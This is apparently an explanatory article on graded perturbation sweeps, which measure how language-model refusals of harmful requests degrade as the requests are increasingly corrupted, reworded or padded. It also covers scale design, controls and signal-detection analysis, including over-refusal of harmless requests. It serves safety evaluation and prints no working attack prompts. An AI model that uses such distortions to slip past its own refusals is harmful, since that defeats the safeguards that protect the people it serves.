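# Graded perturbation sweeps for finding where model refusals break

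## What a graded perturbation sweep measures

A graded perturbation sweep tests how well a language model's refusals hold up as harmful requests become harder to read. A language model is a program, such as the one behind a chatbot, that produces text in response to text. Developers train most of these models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or malicious software. The tester sends the model a set of these requests in plain form, then sends the same requests again in increasingly distorted forms. At each step, the tester records how often the model declines and how often it helps.

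### The terms

A *refusal* is an answer that declines to give the harmful help requested. *Harmful assistance* is an answer that gives usable help with a harmful request, even if it also contains an apology or words of refusal. Some answers are neither, for example when the model misreads the request, answers a different question or produces nonsense. The *judge* is the person, program or model that labels each answer.

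The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that receive harmful assistance under stated test conditions. A model's ASR depends on the requests, the distortion and the number of attempts. A *single-shot ASR* is the ASR from one attempt per request under one fixed condition.

A *perturbation* is a change to the input that is meant to preserve the underlying request. A *level* is one step on a scale of perturbation strength, where level 0 is the unchanged request. A *sweep* tests the same requests at every level of one scale. Many studies perturb requests without running a sweep. For example, *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) took 66 harmful requests that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reliably refused and reworded each one 25 times, for 1,650 runs. This tests how stable refusal is close to the original wording, but the 25 versions aren't ordered by strength, so the results can't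 be plotted as a curve of refusal against perturbation strength.

The *threshold* is the perturbation level at which harmful assistance reaches a rate fixed in advance, such as 5%. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the term differently, for a model's general tendency to refuse rather than a level of perturbation. It measures this tendency with a quantity from signal detection theory, averaged over two sets of requests.

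### An invented example

Suppose a tester has 200 harmful requests and a scale from level 0 to level 6. At level 6, a human can barely read the text. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Level | Refusals | Harmful assistance | Neither | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 | 2 | 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 194 | 3 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 184 | 8 | 8 | 4% |
| 3 | 140 | 36 | 24 | 18% |
| 4 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 35% |
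| 5 | 26 | 44 | 130 | 22% |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 182 | 5% |

The model refuses nearly all of the unchanged requests, and light corruption makes little difference. The ASR then jumps from 4% at level 2 to 18% at level 3, so it crosses the 5% threshold just above level 2, or at level 3 if the tester counts only levels actually run. It peaks at 35%, then falls because the more heavily corrupted requests make the model lose track of what is being asked.

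The refusal rate, by contrast, only falls, from 98% to 4%. A tester who counted every non-refusal as a successful attack would report an ASR of 96% at level 6, where the actual ASR is 5%.

### Doses and stimuli

People varied the strength of something and plotted the response long before language models existed. Calabrese (2016), in *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine*, traces the version that most resembles a sweep to the pharmacologist John Trevan. Trevan was unhappy with attempts to estimate a substance's minimal effective or toxic dose, and proposed estimating the central tendency of a whole group instead. In 1927 he introduced the LD50, the dose that kills half of the exposed population. He also supplied the statistics for deciding how large the group had to be.

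A 5% threshold is closer to the minimal dose that Trevan wanted to get rid of than to the LD50, because in a set of 200 requests it depends on the ten that break most easily. Safety testers have a reason to accept this, since even rare harmful assistance may matter. They may also have no choice, because the invented curve never reaches 50% and so has no counterpart to the LD50. It can still have a *midpoint*, the level at which a fitted curve is halfway between its *floor* and its *ceiling*, the lowest and highest rates that it approaches. If a curve fitted to the rising part ran from 1% to 35%, the midpoint would be level 3, where the curve passed 18%.

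The toxicologists' curve rests on the classical model described in *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003), in which the dose is fixed and responses vary because individuals differ in tolerance. If *T* is an individual's tolerance, the share that responds at dose *x* is the probability that *T* ≤ *x*, so the curve is the cumulative distribution of tolerances. In a sweep, the individuals are the requests. The tester can send the same request to the model at every level, whereas a toxicologist can't retest an animal that has died. But the sweep gives a cumulative distribution only if a request that breaks at one level also breaks at every higher level, and in the invented sweep this stops being true past level 4.

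The experimental procedure comes from the study of perception. By 1860, Gustav Fechner was testing how well people could tell weights apart. According to Cramer, he recognised that human responses to an identical stimulus vary. Modern experiments of this kind yield a *psychometric function*, which relates an observer's performance to a physical quantity of a stimulus, such as the contrast of an image. *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2000) describes the "method of constant stimuli", in which the experimenter runs a block of trials at each of several fixed stimulus levels. A graded perturbation sweep is very nearly the same procedure, with a language model as the observer and corruption in place of contrast. The paper defines a threshold as the stimulus intensity required to produce a given level of performance. Its psychometric function also has a lower bound for guessing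 and an upper bound that can be below 100%, because people blink or lose attention however strong the stimulus is.

A sweep contains two kinds of variation. Requests differ from one another, as animals do in toxicology. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request on one attempt and help with it on the next, much as an observer in a perception study sees a faint flash on some trials and misses it on others. An ASR of 18% could mean that 18% of the requests always get harmful assistance, or that every request gets it 18% of the time. One attempt per request at each level cannot distinguish these cases. Someone who tries each request five times would get harmful assistance at least once on 18% of them in the first case and, if the tries are independent, on about 63% (1 − 0.82⁵) in the second.

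### Severity and attack strength in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers developed graded tests in two fields, security and image recognition. In security, Biggio, Fumera and Roli tested spam filters in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in 2014). They trained eight models on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. A simulated attacker changed up to a set number of words in each spam email in the test set by adding innocent words or obscuring suspicious ones. With no words changed, the eight models performed about equally well. As the limit rose, they got worse at very different rates, and one model stayed clearly ahead throughout. All the spam got through at somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words, depending on the model.

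Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call a plot of this kind a "security evaluation curve". They illustrate it with two hypothetical classifiers, one of which is more accurate than the other without an attack but less accurate once the attack is strong enough. This work added an attacker to the older dose–response idea, so the horizontal axis measures how much the attacker is allowed to change the input.

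*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tests image classifiers without an adversary. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog, snow and sensor noise, to a standard set of photographs at five severity levels each, which gives 75 test conditions. The benchmark made "severity 1 to 5" a familiar scale in image recognition. Its headline score adds up a classifier's errors over the five levels, so it doesn't show how errors change with severity.

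In *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models*, Nicholson (2020) studied when models fail to recognise the same pedestrian across camera views. Borrowing explicitly from perception research, Nicholson recorded a curve of accuracy against the strength of perturbations to the query image.

Research on refusals has since adopted this vocabulary. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) describes a "dose-response range" in which the dose is the strength of a change made inside the model, while the request stays the same. As the dose increased, the model refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate doses and closed at high ones, which is a good reason to plot both rates in any graded test.

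### A scale without a unit

The analogy with doses is weakest on the horizontal axis, because text corruption has no natural unit. A toxicologist measures a dose in milligrams, and another laboratory can weigh out the same amount. One can count altered characters or words, but a single change to the word that gives a request away may disguise the request more than twenty changes elsewhere would. The spam study counted words, but even there the meaning of "ten words" depended on the filter, because the attacker first changed the words with the most weight in that filter's decision.

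Image researchers have had the same problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so they divide each classifier's errors by those of a fixed older network, AlexNet, before comparing corruption types. This adjusts the scores but not the severity levels. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) calibrated the levels of its new image corruptions before testing any model, using 500 images per dataset and two standard measures of similarity between clean and corrupted images. Even so, the new corruptions at severity 5 were often harsher than the natural ones at the same level. Severity numbers were comparable within one type of corruption but did not mean equal difficulty across types.

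The order of the levels is therefore meaningful, but the spacing between them is largely a convention, which affects how to read a steep stretch of the curve. *RefusalBench* (2025) perturbed the source material for questions, without using harmful requests, and checked whether models declined to answer when the material no longer supported an answer. Refusals rose most steeply from low to medium intensity, by an average of 47 percentage points, which the researchers interpreted as suggesting a critical detection threshold in the models. That may be right, but the same rise could occur if the medium perturbations were much stronger than the low ones, and three labelled levels cannot distinguish between these explanations.

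The other weak point is that corruption affects both the model's refusal and its understanding of the request, which is why the invented curve falls again. Curves in toxicology can also change direction. Calabrese describes how Hugo Schulz found in the 1880s that disinfectants which suppressed yeast metabolism at high doses appeared to stimulate it at low ones, and at first suspected an error in the experiment. A later study of carcinogens used a model that allowed only for increases in tumours, which in Calabrese's view obscured any decrease. A tester who assumes that harmful assistance can only rise with the level of corruption risks missing a decrease in the same way.

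### Ordinary noise and deliberate disguise

People mistype, scan documents badly, dictate in noisy rooms and write in languages they half know. A sweep can show how a model handles such input, and the natural summary is an average, with each level weighted by how often it occurs. If, to use more invented figures, 90% of harmful requests arrive at level 0, 8% at level 1 and 2% at level 2, the weighted average of the ASRs in the table is about 1.1%, and levels 3 to 6 hardly matter.

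They matter a great deal if somebody is distorting requests on purpose. That person can choose the level, so the relevant figure is the 35% at level 4, regardless of how often that level occurs by accident. If someone tried every level on every request, between 35% and 86.5% of requests would break at least once. The table doesn't narrow that range because it doesn't show whether the same requests break at each level or different ones do.

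Safety researchers often put both concerns under one heading. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Scales of Justitia*, a survey of safety evaluation, describe robustness testing as covering adversarial inputs and unexpected scenarios alike. The two can come apart, though. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against adversarial images which attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial protection against common perturbations. They also define the two properties differently. For a classifier *f*, an image *x* with correct label *y*, and corruptions *c* drawn from a set *C* according to how common they are, robustness to corruption is

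$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P(f(c(x))=y)\right],$$

the average chance of a correct answer. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

the chance of a correct answer under the worst change δ that fits within a small budget *b*.

A sweep with random or fixed perturbations measures average-case robustness, even at its top level, because raising the level makes the corruption heavier without aiming it any better. In the spam study, each step gave more room to an attacker who knew the filter's weights and made the best possible use of them. An ordinary sweep has no such attacker, so it gives only a lower bound on how often a determined adversary could obtain harmful assistance. A 35% rate in the sweep shows that an adversary can succeed on at least 35% of requests, but a 1% rate leaves almost any higher rate possible.

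Biggio and Roli describe a case where researchers overestimated a detector's robustness because their attack was poorly suited to it. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a detector of malicious PDF files with the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of, and it worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They credited the detector's nonlinear design, but the attack was suited to linear detectors. Biggio and colleagues then built an attack that used the gradient of a nonlinear classifier to choose its changes, and it succeeded. Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

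## Building a scale of perturbation strength

Before running a sweep, the tester has to decide what will increase from one level to the next, and by how much. The table lists common kinds of scale and what one step means on each.

| What varies | One step up means | What else tends to change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text altered | A larger percentage of characters or words contains an error | The number of pieces into which the model splits the text |
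| Degree of rewording | The request shares less wording with the original | Tone and emphasis |
| Explicitness | The wording states the aim less directly | How serious the request sounds |
| Length of surrounding text | More text accompanies the request | The distance between the request and the answer |
| Image or audio noise | A setting such as blur radius goes up, or the ratio of signal to noise goes down | Which details a person can still make out |
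| Noise inside the model | Larger random changes to the numbers the model computes | The model's general competence |

Researchers who measure perturbation strength as the percentage of text altered space their levels differently. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) tested typing errors at rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% on ordinary sentiment and inference tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), also on ordinary tasks, used 10%, 40% and 70%. Going from the second level to the third adds 10 percentage points in the first study and 30 in the second. The percentage also doesn't show how much the errors change the length of the input. Most language models read text in chunks called tokens, and a misspelt word often breaks into more of them, so *Beyond Clean Accuracy* reports the change in length as well.

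Explicitness has no unit, so the tester has to describe each level in words. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, prepared 647 harmful requests in three versions, with the aim implied, stated plainly or stated bluntly. Each original stayed at the level it already fitted, so the unchanged request isn't always at one end of the scale. Two model judges checked that the versions kept the same intent and fell in the right order. Two human annotators confirmed both points but were less consistent at telling the plain version from the blunt one, so a small difference between those two levels may not mean much. The model helped more often when the wording was less explicit.

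A scale of perturbation strength is different from a scale of harm. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorted 300 requests into five levels, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. This isn't a perturbation sweep, because each level holds different requests. The results show how harmful a request has to be before the model refuses it.

Padding length can be measured in tokens, but a token count doesn't fully describe a level, because the padding's content and position also matter. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful and benign tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano did better with passages of unrelated fiction than with random tokens, and better with padding before the task than after it. With more random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's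 refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while that of xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell from about 80%. A tester who changes the padding's content or position along with its length can't tell which change affected the refusal rate.

Noise inside the model isn't strictly a perturbation in the sense defined earlier, because the request stays as it was. Researchers grade it in much the same way, though. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) uses either the share of internal values set to zero or the standard deviation of random noise added to them. In *NoisyCoconut* (2026), a level is the size of the noise relative to the size of the model's internal state:

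$$\|\epsilon\|_2=\sigma\|\mathbf{h}\|_2,$$

where **h** is the list of numbers that makes up the state, ε is the noise and σ is the level. At σ = 0.2 the noise is a fifth as large as the state. This makes levels somewhat easier to compare between models whose internal numbers differ in size.

Adding internal noise doesn't change the request's meaning, but it can stop the model from working. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that in 6 of 10 test cases, internal noise sometimes produced output such as repeated characters and code fragments. A model in that state neither refuses nor helps, so the tester needs to confirm at each noise level that the model can still do ordinary tasks.

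### Requested, applied and measured strength

Requested strength is the setting the tester gives the tool. Applied strength is the number of changes the tool makes. Measured strength is how far the result differs from the original on some metric, such as the share of characters that still match. The three can differ a lot, and many sweeps report only the requested strength.

Chance alone can make the actual strength of a perturbation differ from its setting. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive models are to the form of a question, has a setting for the probability of altering each word. Suppose a tester sets such a tool to 20% and gives it a ten-word request. It will alter two words on average, but if it treats each word independently, it will leave the request untouched about 11% of the time and alter four or more words about 12% of the time. Over 200 requests, the average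 share of words altered will be close to 20%, but individual requests labeled 20% will be altered by quite different amounts.

A worse problem arises when the tool finds nothing to change. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) studied a system that retrieves three passages for each factual question and tells a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer only from them. The questions were harmless. To perturb the source passages, Fasolino's program tried to corrupt between zero and three of them by swapping a name, altering a number or inserting a negation.

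An earlier version of the study mislabelled the lowest level of its scale. A rounding rule in the code could never return zero, so the level labelled uncorrupted had one corrupted passage, as did the level above it. The model got 102 answers right with the "uncorrupted" passages and 115 with the clean ones. A reviewer thought this gap was too lopsided to be random variation and asked Fasolino to look for a fault.

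In the new version, Fasolino logged every edit. When the program requested three corrupted passages, number-swapping delivered all three in only 6% of runs, because most of the passages contained no suitable number. Name-swapping managed it in 29% and negation in 37%. In 418 of the 1,323 runs that requested some corruption, the program changed nothing at all. Fasolino then sorted the runs by the corruption applied:

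| Passages actually corrupted | Runs | Fooled rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0.0–1.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 25.0–47.6% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 40.1–66.5% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 51.5–92.0% |

The fooled rate covers only the questions that the model answered correctly from clean passages. It is the share of those that the model failed to answer correctly from the corrupted passages. This includes cases where the model said it lacked the information, so "fooled" is a slightly strong word. The runs in the top row had the same settings as the others but no edits, so they are a useful check on whether anything else in the procedure was causing errors.

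The applied count isn't a perfect axis either. Passages with several names or numbers are easier to corrupt, so the questions in the bottom row may differ from those in the top row in other ways. With only 37 distinct questions and one model, the study can't separate the effect of corruption from the effect of those differences. Fasolino also withdrew an earlier ranking of the three rules by strength, because the rules had never produced equal amounts of corruption. Name-swapping and number-swapping never both corrupted all three passages for the same question.

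Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, went a step further and mostly assigned levels by measured strength. The study used 100 school mathematics problems and seven families of change, among them rewording, typing errors and added text. For most families the measure was

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{2M}{T},$$

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the original and the altered text. If Golsefid requested level 3 and the score came out in the range for level 2, the problem counted as level 2.

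This fixes the labels within a family, but the same score can still mean different things in two families. Padding a problem to three times its original length *L*, without changing the original words, gives *L* matching characters and a combined length of 4*L*, so the score is 0.5. A problem of unchanged length in which half the characters no longer match also scores 0.5, but it may be nearly unreadable. Golsefid therefore used separate score ranges for each family.

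### Checking that the meaning survives

Surface measures can't establish that an altered text still makes the same request. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) asked a human annotator to rate altered questions from 0, where the meaning or the reasoning was essentially intact, to 3, where the change clearly supported a different answer. When they tried to predict these ratings automatically, a common measure of distance in meaning, which compares numerical summaries of the two texts, correlated with the ratings at about −0.1. A language model given written criteria and examples reached 0.89.

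Le and colleagues wanted strong changes because they were testing whether models alter their answers when the reasons change. They found that more than half of the altered reasoning steps in existing datasets were weak, scoring 0 or 1 on their scale. In a refusal sweep, by contrast, every level should score 0 on such a scale, however mangled the text looks.

A judge's approval is evidence that a perturbation preserves meaning only if the text has really changed and the judge can reject texts whose meaning has changed. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes a library of 68 perturbations and a way to check both. A model judged whether each altered text still meant the same as the original, and edit distance measured how much the text had changed. The library also includes some perturbations that deliberately add or alter content. The judge rated these as the same in meaning 15% of the time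 on average, against 67% for perturbations meant to preserve meaning. The second rate varied widely by type of change. It was 100% for layout changes and 74% for word-level noise such as typing errors, so even ordinary typos cannot be assumed to preserve meaning.

Human checks are slower but help the tester judge how far to trust the model. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators judged whether the questions in each of 1,072 differently worded pairs had exactly the same meaning. They agreed with the automatic check on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. These pairs were legible rewordings of harmless questions, so agreement could be much lower on the heavily corrupted text at the top of a sweep, where the tester needs it most.

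*Brittlebench* treats an altered question as the same if the correct answer is unchanged and the alteration hasn't removed information needed to reach it. Harmful requests have no answer key, but people can run a similar test. Someone who hasn't seen the original writes down what the altered text asks for, and a second person compares this with the original. If the two don't match, that level of perturbation has destroyed the request. Task recovery, by contrast, measures whether the model can work out what the text asks for.

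These checks are best run separately at each level, because an average can hide a failure at one of them. In a hypothetical sweep where the meaning survives in 98% of texts at levels 1 to 5 but only 50% at level 6, the average is still 90%. The tester might also use more than one checker. *RefusalBench* did this for its three levels, requiring every verifying model to agree that a change had reached its intended level.

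Golsefid's checks admitted 4,473 of 5,673 candidates and discarded the rest. In a sweep, discarding only the failed texts is risky because the requests that remain at the top level may be the short or simple ones. The tester would then be comparing different sets of requests across levels. It is better to generate a replacement at the same level or, if that fails, to drop the request from every level.

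Some changes can't alter the meaning of a prompt, so there is no need to check that the meaning survived. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, kept the text identical byte for byte and varied only how it was split into tokens. They compared the effect on a model's internal states with that of typing errors, which change the text as well as its tokens.

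### When a higher level isn't a harder one

A corruption's labeled severity may not match how much it lowers a model's accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that take both images and text on harmless multiple-choice questions, with nine models in the main comparisons. It applied 42 corruptions to the images at low, mid and high severity. Glass blur, which distorts an image as if seen through textured glass, lowered accuracy most at low severity and least at high severity. On one of the two question sets, models in the Qwen3-VL family lost 7.0 percentage points of accuracy at low severity, 5.6 at mid and 4.1 at high. The InternVL3.5 family lost 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1.

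Saxena and colleagues counted how often a lower severity did more damage than the next one up, across every pairing of model and corruption. This happened in 30.2% of cases on the first question set and 56.1% on the second. The second figure probably overstates the problem. If a corruption has no real effect, the results at the three severities differ only by noise and fall in the expected order only one time in six. On the second set, most low-severity corruptions lowered a model's score by no more than one point, or about five questions out of 532. The glass blur results are harder to attribute to noise, because low severity did more damage than high in all four model families.

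The benchmark results are another reason not to compare level numbers across scales. At high severity, image compression lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by 0.3 points, while enlarging the image lowered them by 28.7. Saxena and colleagues publish the setting behind each label, such as rotations of 5, 15 and 30 degrees, so other laboratories can at least reproduce the "high" settings.

In Golsefid's ladder, accuracy held up fairly well from level 0 to level 4 and then dropped sharply at level 5. Between the unchanged problems and level 5, it fell from 98% to 65% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 94% to 46% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The apparent breaking point in a single curve of these results may partly reflect a change in the kind of question rather than a stronger perturbation. One of the seven families consisted of unanswerable questions, with a different kind at each of its five levels.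 The level 5 questions had an impossible premise, and the right response was to point out the problem. Three of the four models did so only 7% or 8% of the time.

Golsefid states that these levels are categories and attributes most of the collapse to them. They may not explain all of it, because level 5 also included the bluntest conflicting instructions, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did markedly worse on those too. On rewording, typing errors, formatting and added text, neither model fell below 80% of its original accuracy at any level. Both models coped well with most kinds of heavy perturbation, although the combined curve alone would suggest that they fail under it.

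### Setting the levels

The safest design varies one kind of perturbation per scale and holds everything else fixed. If levels 1 to 5 add increasing numbers of typing errors and level 6 also adds a long passage of unrelated text, a jump at level 6 can't be attributed to either change alone. The order in which changes are combined can also matter. In Tran's example, capitalising each word and then joining the words turns "hello world" into "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives a different result. To study combinations, a tester can run a separate sweep for each kind of change and then a grid of both. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) used such a grid for noise inside a model on a naming task, with ten values for the share of units disturbed and ten for the size of the disturbance.

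For every altered text, the tester should record the requested setting, the edits made, the measured difference and the random seed, which lets others regenerate the same changes. The log should include texts that came out unchanged. These serve as a check, like Fasolino's top row, and counting them as perturbed would make the model look sturdier than it is.

The best way to choose the spacing between levels is a small trial run on requests that won't appear in the main test. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* set its range by the effect on accuracy, with the mildest noise lowering it by about 5 to 10 percentage points and the most severe leaving only 10% to 25% of answers correct. *NoisyCoconut* ran a preliminary sweep on ordinary tasks from σ = 0 to σ = 50. Accuracy was roughly flat at first, then fell steeply, and ended near the level of guessing. The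 researchers wanted mild noise for their main experiments, so they chose σ = 0.2, where accuracy was still within 2% to 5% of normal. A refusal sweep would need a few levels in the flat part and most of them in the steep part, because wide spacing in the steep part makes it hard to locate the threshold precisely.

A tester can adjust the levels too much during a pilot. If the tester keeps moving them until harmful assistance rises by the same amount at each step, the curve will be a straight line for any model. Reordering the levels by how often the model fails is worse, because it guarantees a rising curve. The tester should order the levels by the amount of change applied, fix them before the main run, and use the same texts for every model.

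Perturbation levels often don't need to be equally spaced. One way to check whether a conclusion depends on the spacing is to relabel the levels. If the labels 0 to 6 in the invented sweep of 200 requests became 0, 1, 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100, the ASR would still cross 5% between the same two sets of texts and peak at the same set. A second model that crossed 5% only at a later set would still cross later than the first. An ordered scale is enough for these findings, and for checking whether an updated model breaks earlier than its predecessor.

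Other results depend on the labels. A straight line from the 4% at level 2 to the 18% at level 3 crosses the 5% threshold at 2.07 on the original scale and at 2.57 on the new one, although the model's behaviour is the same. The steepness of the curve also changes. A tester who wants to report a slope, call a rise sudden or say that one model tolerates twice as much corruption as another needs a measured quantity on the axis, such as the percentage of characters altered. The result applies only to that quantity.

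## Choosing requests, controls and the number of trials

A sweep is a paired design in which every request appears at every level, so a jump in harmful assistance can't come from one level having requests that are easier to break.

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Let *a* and *b* be the outcomes for the same request at two levels, scored 1 for harmful assistance and 0 for anything else. The variance of the average difference over *n* requests is

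$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{n}.$$

The covariance is positive when the same requests tend to break at both levels, and zero for separate batches. In the invented sweep of 200 requests, harmful assistance rose from 8 requests at level 2 to 36 at level 3, an increase of 14 percentage points. With separate batches, the standard error of that increase would be about 3.0 points. With the same requests at both levels, it would be about 2.5 points if the 8 that broke at level 2 all broke again at level 3. Separate batches would need roughly 310 requests each to reach the same standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models, taking the difference on each question before averaging.

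The mix of topics matters too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four fairly small open models. Requests for copyrighted text received full help 45.9% of the time, and nearly nine in ten of them got inconsistent answers, while answers to self-harm requests were almost perfectly stable. Larsen sorted the requests into topics by keyword, so the categories are rough, but a set full of copyright requests would start with a high ASR at level 0, leaving the curve little room to rise.

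One way around this is to keep only requests that the model refuses in plain form. But some requests will pass this screening by luck. A request that gets harmful assistance 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing a single check, and it may then "break" at level 1 even if the perturbation does nothing. It's safer to screen with several answers per request, then collect fresh level 0 answers for the sweep.

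### Three controls

The unchanged request is the baseline, and it needs as many attempts as the perturbed versions get. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), simply repeating unchanged harmful requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% with a check that looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% with a stricter model judge. If a tester tried each perturbed request ten times and each unchanged one once, some of the difference in success rates would come from the extra attempts.

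A sham change should have no effect. If the perturbation program also strips line breaks or reformats the text, the sham sends each request through those steps with the perturbation itself switched off. Fasolino's 418 unedited runs worked this way by accident. A simpler null test runs the unchanged requests twice and compares the results, which shows how much the results vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes its null test from Kaplan's earlier method, which also included a condition known to have no real effect and others known to have a real effect.

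To show that a sham is harmless, a tester has to rule out effects larger than a limit set in advance, not just fail to find a difference. Suppose the sham changes the outcome for 7 of 200 requests, 4 towards harmful assistance and 3 away from it. The net change is half a percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +3 points. A tester whose limit was 5 points either way could accept the sham as harmless, but one whose limit was 2 points would need more requests.

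Controls are harmless requests perturbed in the same way and to the same level as the harmful ones. Without them, a model that refuses every garbled message gets a perfect safety score. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested four models on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and encoded form. It found only two earlier papers with a comparable control. One used a single harmless prompt. The other rewrote fifty harmful requests to be safe while keeping their alarming vocabulary, and under one encoding OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrongly flagged 40% of them as unsafe.

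A good harmless control shares the topic, length and much of the vocabulary of its harmful partner. If the harmful requests are long and technical and the harmless ones are short and chatty, the same setting may corrupt them to different degrees. With matched requests, the tester can compare the applied strength in the two sets, as well as the requested strength.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, combines the two refusal rates. It assumes that each request has some apparent degree of harm, and that harmful and harmless requests form two overlapping bell curves along that scale. The model refuses any request above a cut-off. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and the *criterion* is the position of the cut-off.

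Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right],$$

where *d′* is the sensitivity and *c* the criterion. The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(95%) is 1.645 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. A higher *c* means that the model is less willing to refuse.

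Take an invented model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones at level 0. At level 3 it refuses only 70% of the harmful ones. What happened depends on the harmless controls:

| Condition | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 95% | 5% | 3.3 | 0 |
| Level 3, if less willing to refuse | 70% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Level 3, if less able to tell requests apart | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

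If the model refuses 0.6% of harmless requests, it still separates harmful from harmless requests nearly as well as before, but refuses both less often. If it refuses 30%, it has lost most of its ability to tell them apart (its sensitivity), and its overall willingness to refuse hasn't changed. A developer could respond to lower willingness by making the model more cautious, but if sensitivity has fallen, that would make the model refuse even more harmless requests.

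Estimates of sensitivity are unreliable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. At exactly 0% or 100%, *z* is infinite, so researchers usually add half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. Suppose there are 200 requests of each kind and the model refuses 140 of the harmful ones. If it refuses none of the harmless ones, the sensitivity is about 3.3. One refusal would lower it to 3.0, and two would lower it to 2.8. A change of that size between levels might be due to just a couple of requests.

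The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this with three models and 168,000 answers to factual questions, using the probability a model gave its own answer as the evidence. The assumption failed under every condition. Equal widths would give a slope of 1, but the slopes in the main results were between 0.52 and 0.84.

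Those slopes can't be assumed to hold for refusals, but they show what could go wrong. If the slope in the example were 0.6, moving only the cut-off until the model refused 70% of harmful requests would lower refusals of harmless ones to about 0.02%. The standard formula would then wrongly show sensitivity rising from 3.3 to 4.0. Both refusal rates at each level are therefore worth publishing alongside *d′* and *c*.

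Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the equal-width formulas to refusals in 13 models. They used the same requests throughout and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. Every model was more willing to refuse under prompts that emphasised refusing than under prompts that emphasised answering. The type of prompt accounted for about 29% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the criterion, against 8% for sensitivity. Ten of the models were tested on 850 requests per condition. The other three, all leading commercial models, were tested on only 28 to 30, so their individual figures are much less certain. A sweep should therefore use the same system prompt at every level.

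### What an empty image did to refusals

A sham change can have a large effect. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* attached a plain white image to requests that never mentioned one. The researchers tested 17 open models on 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They used 22 settings, each a model with its reasoning mode fixed on or off.

The empty image clearly moved the criterion (the study's "refusal threshold") in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in 10 and looser in 7. The smallest Qwen3-VL model became stricter, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. One version of LLaVA-1.5 became looser, and its refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. In all 14 settings where refusals clearly changed for both harmful and harmless requests, the two refusal rates moved in the same direction.

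Sensitivity also changed in some settings, clearly falling in 8 and rising in 3. Pixtral-12B counts as one of the looser settings, but its refusal rate fell from 48.2% to 23.8% on harmful requests and barely changed on harmless ones. That looks more like a reduced ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones than a general drop in refusals.

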